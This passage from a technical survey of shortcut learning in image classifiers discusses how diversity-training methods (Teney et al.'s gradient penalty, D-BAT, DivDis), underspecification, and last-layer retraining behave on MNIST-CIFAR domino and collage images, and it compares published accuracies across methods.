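All four give exactly the same scores on the training images, so the classification loss can't distinguish between them. The penalty can, and it pushes the second classifier away from the digit. As written, the penalty is lowest for the last row, where the digit counts as evidence for the opposite class. In 2022, Teney and colleagues switched to the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is lowest when they are at right angles.

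In real images, a digit covers many pixels, so two networks can have a similarity of zero while using different pixels of the same digit. When Teney and colleagues trained the networks one after another, each new network used a different part of the same digit rather than another block. Training them all in parallel worked much better.

| | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
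| 32 networks, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| 8 networks with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| 16 networks with penalty | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| 32 networks with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| 64 networks with penalty | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| 96 networks with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
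| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

Clothing and vehicles, the two hardest blocks, benefit most from a larger collection. The dip on house numbers with 16 networks is probably noise, since that score varied by about ten points between runs. Most of the successful networks did well on only one block. In collections of 32, the best network on house numbers scored 79.3% on that block and close to 50% on the digit and the vehicle. The best network on vehicles also made some use of the clothing, scoring 56.1% on that test.

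Later experiments showed that the penalty is sensitive to the images. When Teney and colleagues redrew the collages in 2022 with smoother shrinking and used a smaller network, eight networks with the original penalty reached only 53.5% on house numbers, and it took 128 networks to reach an average of 79.2%. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduces a rival method called DivDis, reproduced the 2021 result with 16 networks. But on collages of 32 by 32 pixels, networks trained with the same code learned only the digit. The loophole would explain this, because a digit with four times as many pixels can keep more networks different from one another.

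The 2022 method closes most of the loophole with a second penalty, which discourages a network from responding to pixel changes that don't occur in real collages, such as one in a single isolated pixel. With eight networks and a round of fine-tuning, it scored 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, close to the ceiling on every block. It learned which changes are realistic from unlabelled collages in which the blocks appeared in all combinations, which the 2021 method didn't have during training.

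### Choosing the best network with test labels

Each score in the results table comes from the network in the collection that did best on that test set, as measured with the test labels. The four scores in a row can therefore come from four different networks, and no single network has the average in the last column. The network that specializes in house numbers would average about 58% over the four tests, less than the 62% of an ordinary network that reads only the digit.

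Teney and colleagues defend this choice by treating training and selection as separate problems. They wanted to show that the collection contains networks that standard training never finds. The best score is the most that any selection method, existing or future, could achieve. In a real application, they write, the network would be chosen using separate labelled images from the new setting, or by an expert who looks at which part of the image each network responds to. They add that rival methods went through a similar selection less openly, because methods that don't improve test scores rarely get published.

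On the collages, the defence holds for the claim that the collection contains such networks. The best of 96 networks guessing at random would score only about 51%, so a score of 61.7% on vehicles must reflect an ability to recognise them. The defence doesn't cover choosing one usable classifier, which still requires labels for images whose blocks conflict. According to a bound in Lee and colleagues, if the best of 32 networks is 11 points more accurate than the runner-up, about 1,200 randomly chosen labelled images are enough to identify it with 95% probability. That is far fewer than the 51,200 training collages, none of which can replace these images.

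### Why the training set cannot settle the question

The reason is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. In the simple case of one digit and one vehicle, the training set contains only two of the four possible combinations, so four rules fit every training image.

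| Digit, vehicle | Follow the digit | Follow the vehicle | Class 1 only if both say so | Class 1 if either says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, automobile (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, truck (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, truck (never in training) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, automobile (never in training) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With four blocks there are 16 combinations. The training set again contains only two of them, and each of the other 14 can get either label, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the training set.

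If two of these rules agree on every training image, they have the same error on those images by any measure. They also have the same error on a validation set drawn from the same source, because it contains only images whose blocks agree. Collecting more images of this kind, even without limit, doesn't help. The learning algorithm or information outside this data must therefore determine which of the two rules a network follows. Teney and colleagues list several kinds of such information, including data from several different environments, pairs of images that differ only in the relevant feature, and expert knowledge of the task.

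### Where the argument needs qualifying

The argument holds for rules that read their blocks perfectly, but the networks in the experiment do not. On new collages whose blocks all agree, a network that reads only the digit is right 99.7% of the time, and one that reads only the vehicle is right at most about 68.7% of the time. The digit network therefore scores higher on an ordinary validation set. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the feature the user wants predicts the training labels less well than the shortcut does. The collages contain some of both. In 2022, Teney and colleagues defined underspecification by counting only models with low error on training and validation data, and a vehicle specialist with 61.7% accuracy would hardly qualify.

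This makes the practical problem worse, because someone who wants a vehicle classifier but chooses by validation score will reject it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found the same conflict in natural data, where the models that do best on new kinds of data are sometimes not those that do best on the original kind.

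The collages also show a weakness in a common test for underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues train the same network from different random starting points and check whether the trained networks behave differently under changed conditions. This test can miss an ambiguity in the data if the learning algorithm has a strong enough bias. The collages would look fully specified, since all 32 ordinary networks rely on the digit.

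Changing a network's architecture can affect this preference, although Teney and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it has no effect. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. On ten-class collages of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, networks with the standard curve used only the digit. Networks with a different curve relied more on the photograph, but went back to relying mainly on the digit if trained for long enough. The researchers had found that curve by testing candidates on labelled images in which only the photograph was informative, so their choice of curve supplied information that the training set lacked.

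In experiments with CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that the best strength of simplicity bias varied with both the task and the architecture.

As in the two-part images, then, relying on the digit is wrong only because the designer scores the test by another block. Even a network that read all four blocks perfectly and followed the majority, guessing when they split evenly, would score only about 69% on each test set, because the three random blocks often contradict the informative one.

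People can call the metal token in the chest X-rays a wrong clue because they know where it comes from. Teney and colleagues make a similar point about a set of activity photographs that shows climbers on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images. They note that the task could equally have been to recognise places, with the same pictures and labels.

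## Domino splits that move the label to the hard half at test time (2022)

The four-part collages had no single right answer. In 2022, two groups returned to two-part images and used the hard half to define the correct label. The halves always agree in their training images, but the easy half, a digit, is random in their test images. Each method then gets one score instead of four, and a network that uses only the digit would score about 50%.

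Pagliardini and colleagues used such images to test a training method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). One of their datasets joins zeros to coats and ones to dresses, and another joins zeros to cars and ones to trucks. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on digits paired with cars and trucks. The two groups worked at the same time, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published both papers in 2023.

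Deciding that the vehicle determines the correct label doesn't change the training set, which is still consistent with four different rules. Both methods therefore need information from outside the training set. They get it from unlabelled images during training and from a small amount of guidance afterwards, usually labels.

### Unlabelled images as a third ingredient

An unlabelled image of a 0 above a truck shows that this combination occurs, but not which class it belongs to. A classifier that relies on the digit and one that relies on the vehicle classify it differently. D-BAT and DivDis use such images to train classifiers that agree on the labelled images and differ on the unlabelled ones.

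Pagliardini and colleagues chose the unlabelled images in two ways. The first set has the same classes as the training images and pairs digits with pictures as the test set does. The second set puts zeros and ones above pictures from classes that appear in neither training nor testing, such as frogs in place of cars and trucks. The second set is closer to a real application, where nobody may have images from the new setting yet. Neither set reuses pictures from the training, validation or test sets.

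They also tried to generate suitable images by altering training examples until two classifiers disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for pictures. Tiny pixel changes can alter a deep network's answer, so two networks can disagree on an altered picture even if both rely on the same feature.

An experiment with coloured digits shows that the unlabelled images need to contain the easy feature. Each training digit from 0 to 4 had its own colour, so colour was the easy feature and shape the hard one. With standard training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 27.1%. D-BAT raised it to 90.1% when the unlabelled images were digits from 5 to 9 in similar colours, but accuracy was 25.0% when those unlabelled digits had no colour. Without colour in the unlabelled images, a second network can make different predictions from the first on them and still use colour on other images.

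The unlabelled images can help to produce a classifier that uses the vehicle alongside one that uses the digit. But they contain no evidence that the vehicle classifier is the one to keep, because nothing in them marks either half of a domino as the one that determines the label.

### D-BAT: a second network that contradicts the first

D-BAT trains its networks one after another.

1. Train the first network in the standard way. On domino images, it learns to read the digit.
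2. Keep the first network fixed and start a second one from random weights.
3. At each step, draw labelled and unlabelled images. Adjust the second network to classify the labelled ones correctly and to contradict the first network on the unlabelled ones.

For an unlabelled image, let *p*₁(0) and *p*₁(1) be the probabilities that the first network gives to the two classes, and *p*₂(0) and *p*₂(1) those of the second. The agreement loss is

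−log(*p*₁(0) × *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) × *p*₂(0)).

The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities. The loss is zero when they are certain to differ, and it grows without limit as they become certain to agree. The second network minimises

(classification loss on the training images) + *α* × (agreement loss on the unlabelled images),

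where *α* sets the strength of the second term.

D-BAT comes from a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule fits both the training images and the test images. If so, the first network's test error is at most its disagreement with the most different rule that still fits the training images. D-BAT searches for that rule. For a network that reads the digit and is tested with random digits, that rule is to follow the vehicle. The network and this rule disagree on 50% of the test images, which equals the network's error rate.

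The paper proves this for two binary features (Theorem 3.1). The digit is *c*, and the vehicle is *s*, which is 0 for an automobile and 1 for a truck. The training set contains only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the first network always outputs *c*. The unlabelled images are the conflicting pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), in equal numbers.

For (0, 1), the first network assigns probability 1 to class 0, so the agreement loss reduces to −log *p*₂(1). For (1, 0), it reduces to −log *p*₂(0). Both losses are zero only if the second network predicts 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). The training labels already determine its predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In all four cases it predicts *s*, so its prediction depends only on the vehicle, not the digit.

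The next table gives the average agreement loss for the four rules that fit the training set, assuming both networks are 99% confident in their answers. The 99% figure keeps the losses finite.

| Second network's rule | Answer to 0 with truck | Answer to 1 with automobile | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 0 | 1 | 3.92 |
| Follow the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Class 1 only if both say so | 0 | 0 | 1.97 |
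| Class 1 if either says so | 1 | 1 | 1.97 |

Pagliardini and colleagues considered training both networks at once but found it unstable. The table suggests another reason to keep the first network fixed. The last two rules give opposite answers on both conflicting pairs, so two networks that learned them together would satisfy the loss as well as one network that reads the digit and one that reads the vehicle. But each would score only 75% when the digits are random.

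As worded, the theorem allows the unlabelled set to include every combination of digit, vehicle and label missing from training, including images with matching halves and the wrong label, but the printed proof uses only the two conflicting pairs. The proof also assumes that the second network receives the vehicle's class as a clean 0 or 1. It identifies the rule with the lowest loss, but a real network has to learn that rule from the pixels by gradient descent.

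### D-BAT's scores on clothing and vehicles

Pagliardini and colleagues used variants of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and averaged their results over five runs. The published accuracies with random digits are as follows.

| Hard half | Standard training | D-BAT, test-like unlabelled images | D-BAT, unused classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
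| Car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The method almost solves the clothing version, even with unused classes. The gain on vehicles is much smaller, and with unused classes the method scores only eight points above the floor.

An earlier version of the paper reports accuracy both on aligned images and on images with random digits, which shows how much the second network still used the digit. A random digit matches half the time, so accuracy on conflicting images, calculated in the last column below, is twice the random-digit accuracy minus the aligned accuracy. This version also has a dataset with digits in both halves, 0 or 1 above and 7 or 9 below, and its test-like unlabelled images always conflict.

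| Hard half | Unlabelled images | Aligned | Digit random | Conflicting (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | always conflicting | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| 7 or 9 | unused classes | 98.9% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| Coat or dress | always conflicting | 98.1% | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Coat or dress | unused classes | 95.4% | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Car or truck | always conflicting | 96.2% | 83.6% | 71.0% |
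| Car or truck | unused classes | 90.4% | 53.5% | 16.6% |

A network that uses only the hard half would have the same accuracy in all three columns, and the first row comes close to this. In the last row, D-BAT mostly produced a second network that is worse at reading the digit. This network still predicts the digit's label on about five out of six conflicting images, and it makes more mistakes on aligned images than the first network, which gets 99.9% of them right.

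The agreement loss helps explain the weak results with unused classes. Suppose the second network follows the digit when the lower picture is a car or a truck, and gives the opposite answer when it is anything else. This network fits the training set and contradicts the first network on every unlabelled image, so its agreement loss is about 0.02. But it doesn't have to tell cars from trucks, and it would score 50% on the test. A network that does tell cars from trucks, but is undecided about unfamiliar classes, has a worse agreement loss of 0.69.

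Pagliardini and colleagues describe this loophole in general and give the example of training on birds with buildings as the unlabelled images. They suspect that larger networks find such loopholes more easily, which would explain why their larger networks needed smaller values of *α*. Across their experiments, *α* ranged from 1 down to one millionth.

The loophole doesn't explain why unused classes worked so well with clothing. A likely reason is that following the digit incurs a penalty of 3.92, which a network can reduce to 0.69 by giving both labels equal probability. If coats and dresses are easy enough to tell apart, ignoring the digit and learning to classify the clothing may be easier than learning when to reverse the digit. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because none of these unlabelled images contains a coat or a dress.

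### Which images chose the better network

D-BAT produces two networks, and the scores are for the one that did better on validation images with random digits. According to the appendix to the published paper, the experiments with unused classes also used validation images of this kind. The figures of 89.0% and 58.0% therefore depend on labelled test-like images, which were used to choose between the networks but not to train them.

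As with the collages, the digit reader would have scored higher on an ordinary validation set. In the earlier version's vehicle experiments, the first network classifies 99.9% of aligned images correctly, compared with 96.2% or 90.4% for the second.

Under the bound from Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier, about 160 randomly chosen test-like images are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50.0% from one of 73.3% with 95% probability. Distinguishing 50.0% from 58.0% takes almost 1,400 images. The bound is conservative, so fewer images will often be enough.

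### DivDis: one network with several heads

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, describe two main differences between D-BAT and DivDis. D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence, while DivDis trains all its classifiers at once on top of a shared network. The methods also use different measures of how much the classifiers differ.

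The shared network in DivDis turns an image into a list of internal features. Several small classifiers, called heads, each read this list and give an answer. Lee and colleagues usually use two. The training loss has three parts:

- the classification loss of every head on the labelled images;
- the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled images;
- an optional penalty for any head whose answers to the unlabelled images have the wrong overall mix of classes, such as one that calls almost everything a truck.

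Mutual information measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled images on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*, it is

the sum over all *a* and *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))].

Mutual information is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues estimate the shares by averaging the heads' probabilities over a batch of images, while D-BAT's agreement loss can be calculated from one image at a time.

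With random digits, each of the four digit-vehicle combinations makes up a quarter of the unlabelled images. If both heads classify by the digit, their mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. If the second head uses the vehicle instead, the mutual information is zero. If it uses either of the two rules that combine the halves, the value is 0.22. The pair of combined rules that could satisfy D-BAT's loss has a mutual information of 0.08. DivDis's loss is therefore lowest when one head uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle, even though DivDis trains both heads together.

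Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two classifiers can disagree completely and still use the same feature. In their example, the second classifier reverses every answer the first gives on the unlabelled images. This is the same loophole as with frogs in place of vehicles. Mutual information closes it because the first classifier's answers predict the second's equally well whether the second always copies or always reverses them.

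Pagliardini and colleagues reply that the same property can penalise the right solution. If the halves of every unlabelled image conflict, a model that classifies by the vehicle always gives the opposite answer to one that classifies by the digit, so their mutual information is at its maximum. They demonstrate this with points in a square, where the unlabelled points come only from the two corners in which a horizontal and a vertical boundary give opposite answers. Maximising disagreement then selects the correct vertical boundary, while minimising mutual information selects a diagonal one.

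Lee and colleagues use a version in which the unlabelled points cover the whole square, so the objection doesn't apply. Both heads first learn similar boundaries, then separate after about 100 training steps, with one head for each feature. Which loss is better therefore depends on how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues later found both methods highly sensitive to this frequency.

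### Choosing a head with one label

To choose a head after training, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, ask for the labels of the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. On digits with cars and trucks, one label was enough. If a head that relies on the digit predicts "automobile" and one that relies on the vehicle predicts "truck", the image's label shows which head is correct.

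Choosing images at random is less efficient, because the heads' predictions match on many of them. It needed 32 labels to work about as well.

A third way to choose a head needs no new labels. Grad-CAM, a visualisation method, highlights the regions of a picture that most affect each head's answer. On training images, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, although both gave the same label. An observer who knows that the task is to classify vehicles can then choose the second head. This choice still relies on information from outside the training set, namely the observer's knowledge of the task.

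With unlabelled images like those in the test set, the chosen head scored over 75% when the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, compared with 50% for standard training. D-BAT's published score is similar, at 73.3%, but the scores come from separate experiments, so they don't show which method is better. Both are well below the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on vehicles alone in 2020, though a small network probably wouldn't reach 95.4% even without the digit.

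### DivDis on the collages

With two classes, D-BAT can't usefully train more than two networks. If the first predicts "automobile" and the second "truck", a third must match one of them. Pagliardini and colleagues found that additional networks predicted neither class with confidence on the unlabelled images. Independence has no such limit, since four networks that each rely on a different random block can all be independent. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested DivDis on the four-block collages of Teney and colleagues.

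They compared it with the 2021 method, which penalises networks for responding to the same pixels. As in 2021, each score comes from the best classifier for that block. The last column shows how many parameters the networks have.

| 16-by-16 collages | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% | 3,428 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% | 3,496 |
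| Pixel penalty, 16 networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 54,304 |
| Pixel penalty, 16 heads on a shared network | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 3,904 |

DivDis with four heads does about as well on average as 16 separate networks, and each extra head adds only 34 parameters. The pixel penalty fails when its classifiers share a network. With only two heads, DivDis still scores above chance on both house numbers and clothing. The head that classifies the digit accurately can't also do well on either of those tests, so the other head must use both blocks.

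DivDis is weaker on the vehicle block, where the small network's ceiling is 68.7%. DivDis's four heads cover 18% of the distance from chance to that ceiling, while the 2021 method's 16 separate networks cover 45%. DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on unlabelled collages whose blocks appeared in random combinations, and the 2021 method did not. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 method does better when it trains up to 96 networks.

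The ranking changes on the 32-by-32 collages, which keep more of the detail in the clothing and vehicles.

| 32-by-32 collages | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 4 heads | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |
| Pixel penalty, 16 networks | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |

At this size, the pixel penalty finds little besides the digit. DivDis avoids this problem because it compares answers instead of pixels, and there are two possible answers at any resolution. But its score on vehicles didn't rise with the extra detail, so low resolution was probably not the main obstacle on that block.

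Pagliardini and colleagues found a similar weakness in the pixel penalty on their dominoes with digits in both halves. With two classifiers, the penalty either reduced accuracy on aligned images or barely improved accuracy with random digits. They suggest it may need many more classifiers.

### Why reweighting has nothing to work with

Many methods against shortcuts give extra weight to the training images that contradict the shortcut. With 50,000 training images and a 95% correlation, 2,500 images conflict. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 47,500. A network that reads only the digit then has a weighted accuracy of 50% instead of 95%, so learning the vehicles would raise its accuracy much more. At a 99% correlation, only 500 images conflict, and each must count 99 times. At 100%, no images conflict, so reweighting them is impossible.

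The methods differ in how they find the images to emphasise. Group DRO uses group labels and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Under complete correlation, only two of the four groups exist, and a digit reader classifies both correctly. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary network and then gives more weight to the images it misclassified. Learning from Failure trains two networks together and directs the second towards images that conflict with the feature the first relies on. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that JTT and Learning from Failure both depend on mistakes by the first network, which a digit reader rarely makes on these images.

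Lee and colleagues confirmed the problem for group DRO and JTT on digits paired with cars and trucks. With complete correlation, neither method did better than the 50% accuracy of standard training. Only DivDis had unlabelled images with conflicting halves, so this comparison doesn't show that it makes better use of the same data. The gap between DivDis and the other methods closed as Lee and colleagues added images with conflicting halves to the labelled training set. Their mix ratio for these training sets runs from 0 (complete correlation) to 1 (the test distribution), so a ratio of 1 is a mix rate of 50%.

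Pagliardini and colleagues also tried a method that searches a trained network for a smaller subnetwork free of the shortcut. On the dominoes with digits in both halves, the subnetworks it found did no better than chance when the upper digit was random. They think the original network had learned to ignore the lower digit completely, which left no useful subnetwork to find.

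## Whether the hard half is unlearned or only unused (2022 to 2026)

A network that fails on domino images with random digits may never have learned to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues suspected something like this when their search for a better subnetwork found nothing. The network may instead contain information about the vehicle but give it too little weight to change the answer.

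These explanations correspond to two parts of an image classifier. Most of the layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The vehicle is unlearned if the features don't distinguish cars from trucks, and unused if they do but the last layer's weights favour the digit.

The difference affects how to repair the classifier. Training a new last layer takes little compute and relatively few labelled images, but it can work only if the network has already learned the features of the hard half. Otherwise, the whole network needs different data or a different training method.

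Shuffling one half of the image tests whether the network uses that half, and decoding tests whether the information is present. But successful decoding doesn't prove that the network learned about vehicles, because features it learned for recognizing digits, or features from its random starting weights, may also help separate cars from trucks.

### Three hard halves at three correlation strengths

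Kirichenko and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. They trained it from random weights for 500 passes through the data, using each of their three pairs of lower-half classes (7 and 9, coat and dress, car and truck) at correlations of 100%, 99% and 95%. They then compared four worst-group accuracies.

| Measure | Test images | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
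| Original | Four equal groups | The network as trained |
| Core-only | Upper half black | The network as trained |
| Decoded | Four equal groups | The same features with a new last layer |
| Optimal | Upper half black | A network trained only on such images |

At complete correlation, the original accuracy was 0%. At 99% and 95% correlation, the networks did much better on the original test images, and better still when the upper half was black. The decoded accuracy almost matched the optimal accuracy for all three pairs, so the features were nearly as good as those of a network trained without the shortcut. The last layer was the main remaining limit on the original accuracy.

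One conflicting image in every hundred was therefore enough for the network to learn about vehicles. The 2020 experiments had not settled this for domino images, and on synthetic data the networks had only memorised the exceptions. Memorisation can't explain the domino result, because the decoded accuracy was measured on new images.

When the two halves were completely correlated, decoding the complex half still worked well for the digits 7 and 9 and for clothing, but not for vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks represent the complex half even in these extreme cases. They see no conflict with the 2020 result, which concerned the network's output rather than its internal features.

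When the two halves always agree in training, core-only accuracy can't show whether the network failed to learn the core feature or learned it but doesn't use it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used the same blanked images to compare easy and hard shortcuts for the same core feature under this condition. Core-only accuracy stayed above 98% when the shortcut was harder to learn than the core feature, and fell to about 50% when it was easier. This shows that the network relies on whichever half is easier, but the 50% score could mean either that the last layer receives no vehicle features or that it receives them but gives more weight to the black square, which it treats as a faint 1.

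### What a network trained on digits already provides

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Filters that respond to the strokes of a 0 or a 1 in the upper half therefore also respond to lines and edges in the lower half. Some of the decoded accuracy could come from these filters, even if the network learned nothing from the lower half during training.

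To measure this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the upper digits alone, then trained a new last layer on complete domino images to predict the lower half's label. The next table compares the result with decoding from a network trained on images whose two halves always agreed.

| Hard half | Trained on the upper digit only | Trained on both halves, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | about 99% |
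| Coat or dress | 92.1% | similar |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | similar |

Only the first row is clear evidence of learning at complete correlation. Seeing the lower digits in training cut the decoding error from 7.5% to about 1%, although the network did not use them in its answers. This also casts doubt on how Pagliardini and colleagues explained their failed subnetwork search, which used the same pair of halves. The information may have been present in a form that removing connections couldn't isolate, though the two groups used different networks.

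Coats and dresses differ so much in outline that stroke detectors alone can separate them about 92% of the time, and training on clothing added little or nothing to that baseline. For vehicles, the network did no better than one that had never been trained on them, which suggests that it hadn't learned them. At 99% and 95% correlation, decoding accuracy was above the baseline for all three pairs.

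This baseline shows whether the lower half contributed anything to training, but not what an untrained network would provide. Training on digits could improve on the random starting features or destroy some of the information in them.

### Retraining only the last layer

The decoding test doubles as a repair. Kirichenko and colleagues call the method Deep Feature Reweighting, or last-layer retraining.

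1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep everything else fixed.
3. Train a new last layer from scratch on images in which all four groups are equally common.

In the balanced images, the digit doesn't predict the label, so features that track the digit no longer help. In the invented network that gives the digit five points and the vehicle one, a new last layer could reduce the digit's contribution to zero and keep the vehicle's. In the experiments, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights encourages the new layer to drop features that don't help it predict the label.

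The method needs labelled images with conflicting halves. The 20% that Kirichenko and colleagues reserve would be 2,000 images, or 500 per group, if each car and truck photograph in CIFAR-10's training set appears once. They point out that nearly all competing methods use such images to tune their settings, and argue that anyone who has them should also train on them. This is a fair reply to rivals, but a classifier repaired with these images is not evidence of what a network can learn from correlated images alone.

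In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel looked at how the repair works. Their main experiments replace images with strings of +1s and −1s. Each feature is a parity, the product of a chosen set of entries, and a parity of more entries is harder to learn. In one experiment, the shortcut is a parity of four entries and the core feature is a parity of ten, and the two agree 90% of the time. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and receives new examples at every step, so it can't reduce its errors by memorising examples.

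The hidden units split into two groups. One group learns the shortcut and stays with it, while the other gradually learns the core feature. Retraining the last layer helps mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut group. The shortcut remains decodable even after the network has learned the core feature well. Finding the shortcut or the vehicle in the features therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

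These experiments also suggest why raising the correlation from 99% to 100% matters so much. The time needed to learn the core feature changes little until the correlation passes a threshold, then increases sharply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, so a feature can look unlearned after a limited number of training steps when the network has only been slow to learn it. At 100%, the network never makes the errors that would drive further learning. Qiu and colleagues also tracked decoding on MNIST-CIFAR images at 90% correlation and report that learning followed a similar course.

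Last-layer retraining works less well if individual features respond to both halves of the image. Qiu and colleagues found the two kinds of information largely separate in the last layer's inputs, but *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found them mixed on MNIST-CIFAR dominoes. A convolutional network produces a map for each feature, with one number per position in the image. The upper part of the map mostly reflects the digit and the lower part the vehicle. The network then averages each map into a single number, which removes information about position.

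Suppose one map responds to vertical lines. Its average is high if the digit is a 1, but also if the photograph shows a truck with tall, straight sides. The last layer receives only the average, so it can't distinguish these cases using this feature alone. Other features may distinguish them, but aren't guaranteed to.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* reports a score that is higher when the digit has less influence. The network scored 69.9% with standard training. Retraining its final convolutional layer as well as the last layer raised the score to 85.7%, and adding an extra layer after the averaging gave 83.0%. The digit still had some influence in both cases. A low decoded accuracy can therefore mean that averaging mixed the two halves together, even if the network distinguished them at an earlier stage.

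### Splitting the loss between the features and the last layer

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) avoided this mixing by giving each half its own network. One ResNet-18 sees only the MNIST digit, another sees only the CIFAR-10 photograph, and each produces 512 features. A single last layer receives all 1,024 features. The dataset is a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which each digit always appears with the same class of photograph. Random guessing scores 10%.

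To test the photograph alone, they keep its features and replace the digit's 512 features with their average over all MNIST images. This avoids putting a black square in place of the digit, which would give the network a picture unlike any it saw in training. Because the last layer only adds up weighted features, the averaged features add exactly the digit's average contribution to each class score. That contribution can still favour some classes over others.

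With standard training, accuracy was 97.4% when only the digit varied and 51.9% when only the photograph varied. In a separate run with random digits from the start, accuracy on photographs reached 88.5%. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy on photographs by 36.6 percentage points.

Addepalli and colleagues then kept the standard features and trained a new last layer on images with random digits. Accuracy on photographs rose from 51.9% to 65.1%. By this measure, the last layer accounted for 13.2 of the 36.6 points lost, or about a third. The features lacked the information needed to recover the other two thirds, at least in a form a linear classifier could use.

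Retraining the last layer on the original, fully correlated images instead gave an accuracy of only 52.7%, so the improvement came from the conflicting images rather than from retraining alone.

The network for photographs receives no digits, so none of the 65.1% can come from digit detectors, though its random starting weights may account for some of it. The 51.9% also shows a weaker kind of use than the term may suggest. The test shows that the photograph can determine the answer when the digit is neutral, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the two conflict. The invented network, for example, would score 100% on this test but 0% on real conflicting images.

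### Why the last layer favours the easy half

Addepalli and colleagues propose that a last layer that maximises its margin uses all the informative features it receives, but that the rest of the network gives it many near-copies of the simple feature and few of the complex one. They call this the feature replication hypothesis.

They prove the effect for a small example with a label *y* of +1 or −1. It has two features, called the digit and the vehicle here to match the domino images. Each equals *y* plus random noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so both are equally reliable. If the last layer receives each feature once, the maximum-margin classifier gives both a weight of 1. If it receives *d* copies of the digit and one of the vehicle, every number gets the weight

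2/(*d* + 1).

The digit's copies then have a combined weight of 2*d*/(*d* + 1), which is *d* times the vehicle's weight. With five copies, the digit has a weight of 5/3 and the vehicle 1/3, the same five-to-one ratio as in the invented network. On a conflicting image with the digit at −1 and the vehicle at +1, the score is −4/3, so the digit determines the prediction. With one copy of each, the two would cancel out.

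The direct evidence for replication comes from coloured digits. A four-layer network learned to separate 1s from 5s, with colour as an additional clue. Of its 32 features, 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and only four with shape. The network was 99.9% accurate on images like those in training and 59.1% accurate on images with random colours. The feature count supports the replication hypothesis, but for a different type of image and a smaller network.

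The proposed remedy is a penalty that makes the last layer's scores preserve information about all the features. If *f*(*x*) is the list of features for an image and *Wf*(*x*) the list of class scores, a second function *T* tries to reconstruct the features from the scores. The penalty is the size of the error,

‖*f*(*x*) − *T*(*Wf*(*x*))‖.

If the scores depended only on the digit, *T* could not recover how the photographs differ within a class. In the small example, the penalty is lowest when the digit's copies have the same total weight as the single vehicle feature, so five copies have no more influence than one.

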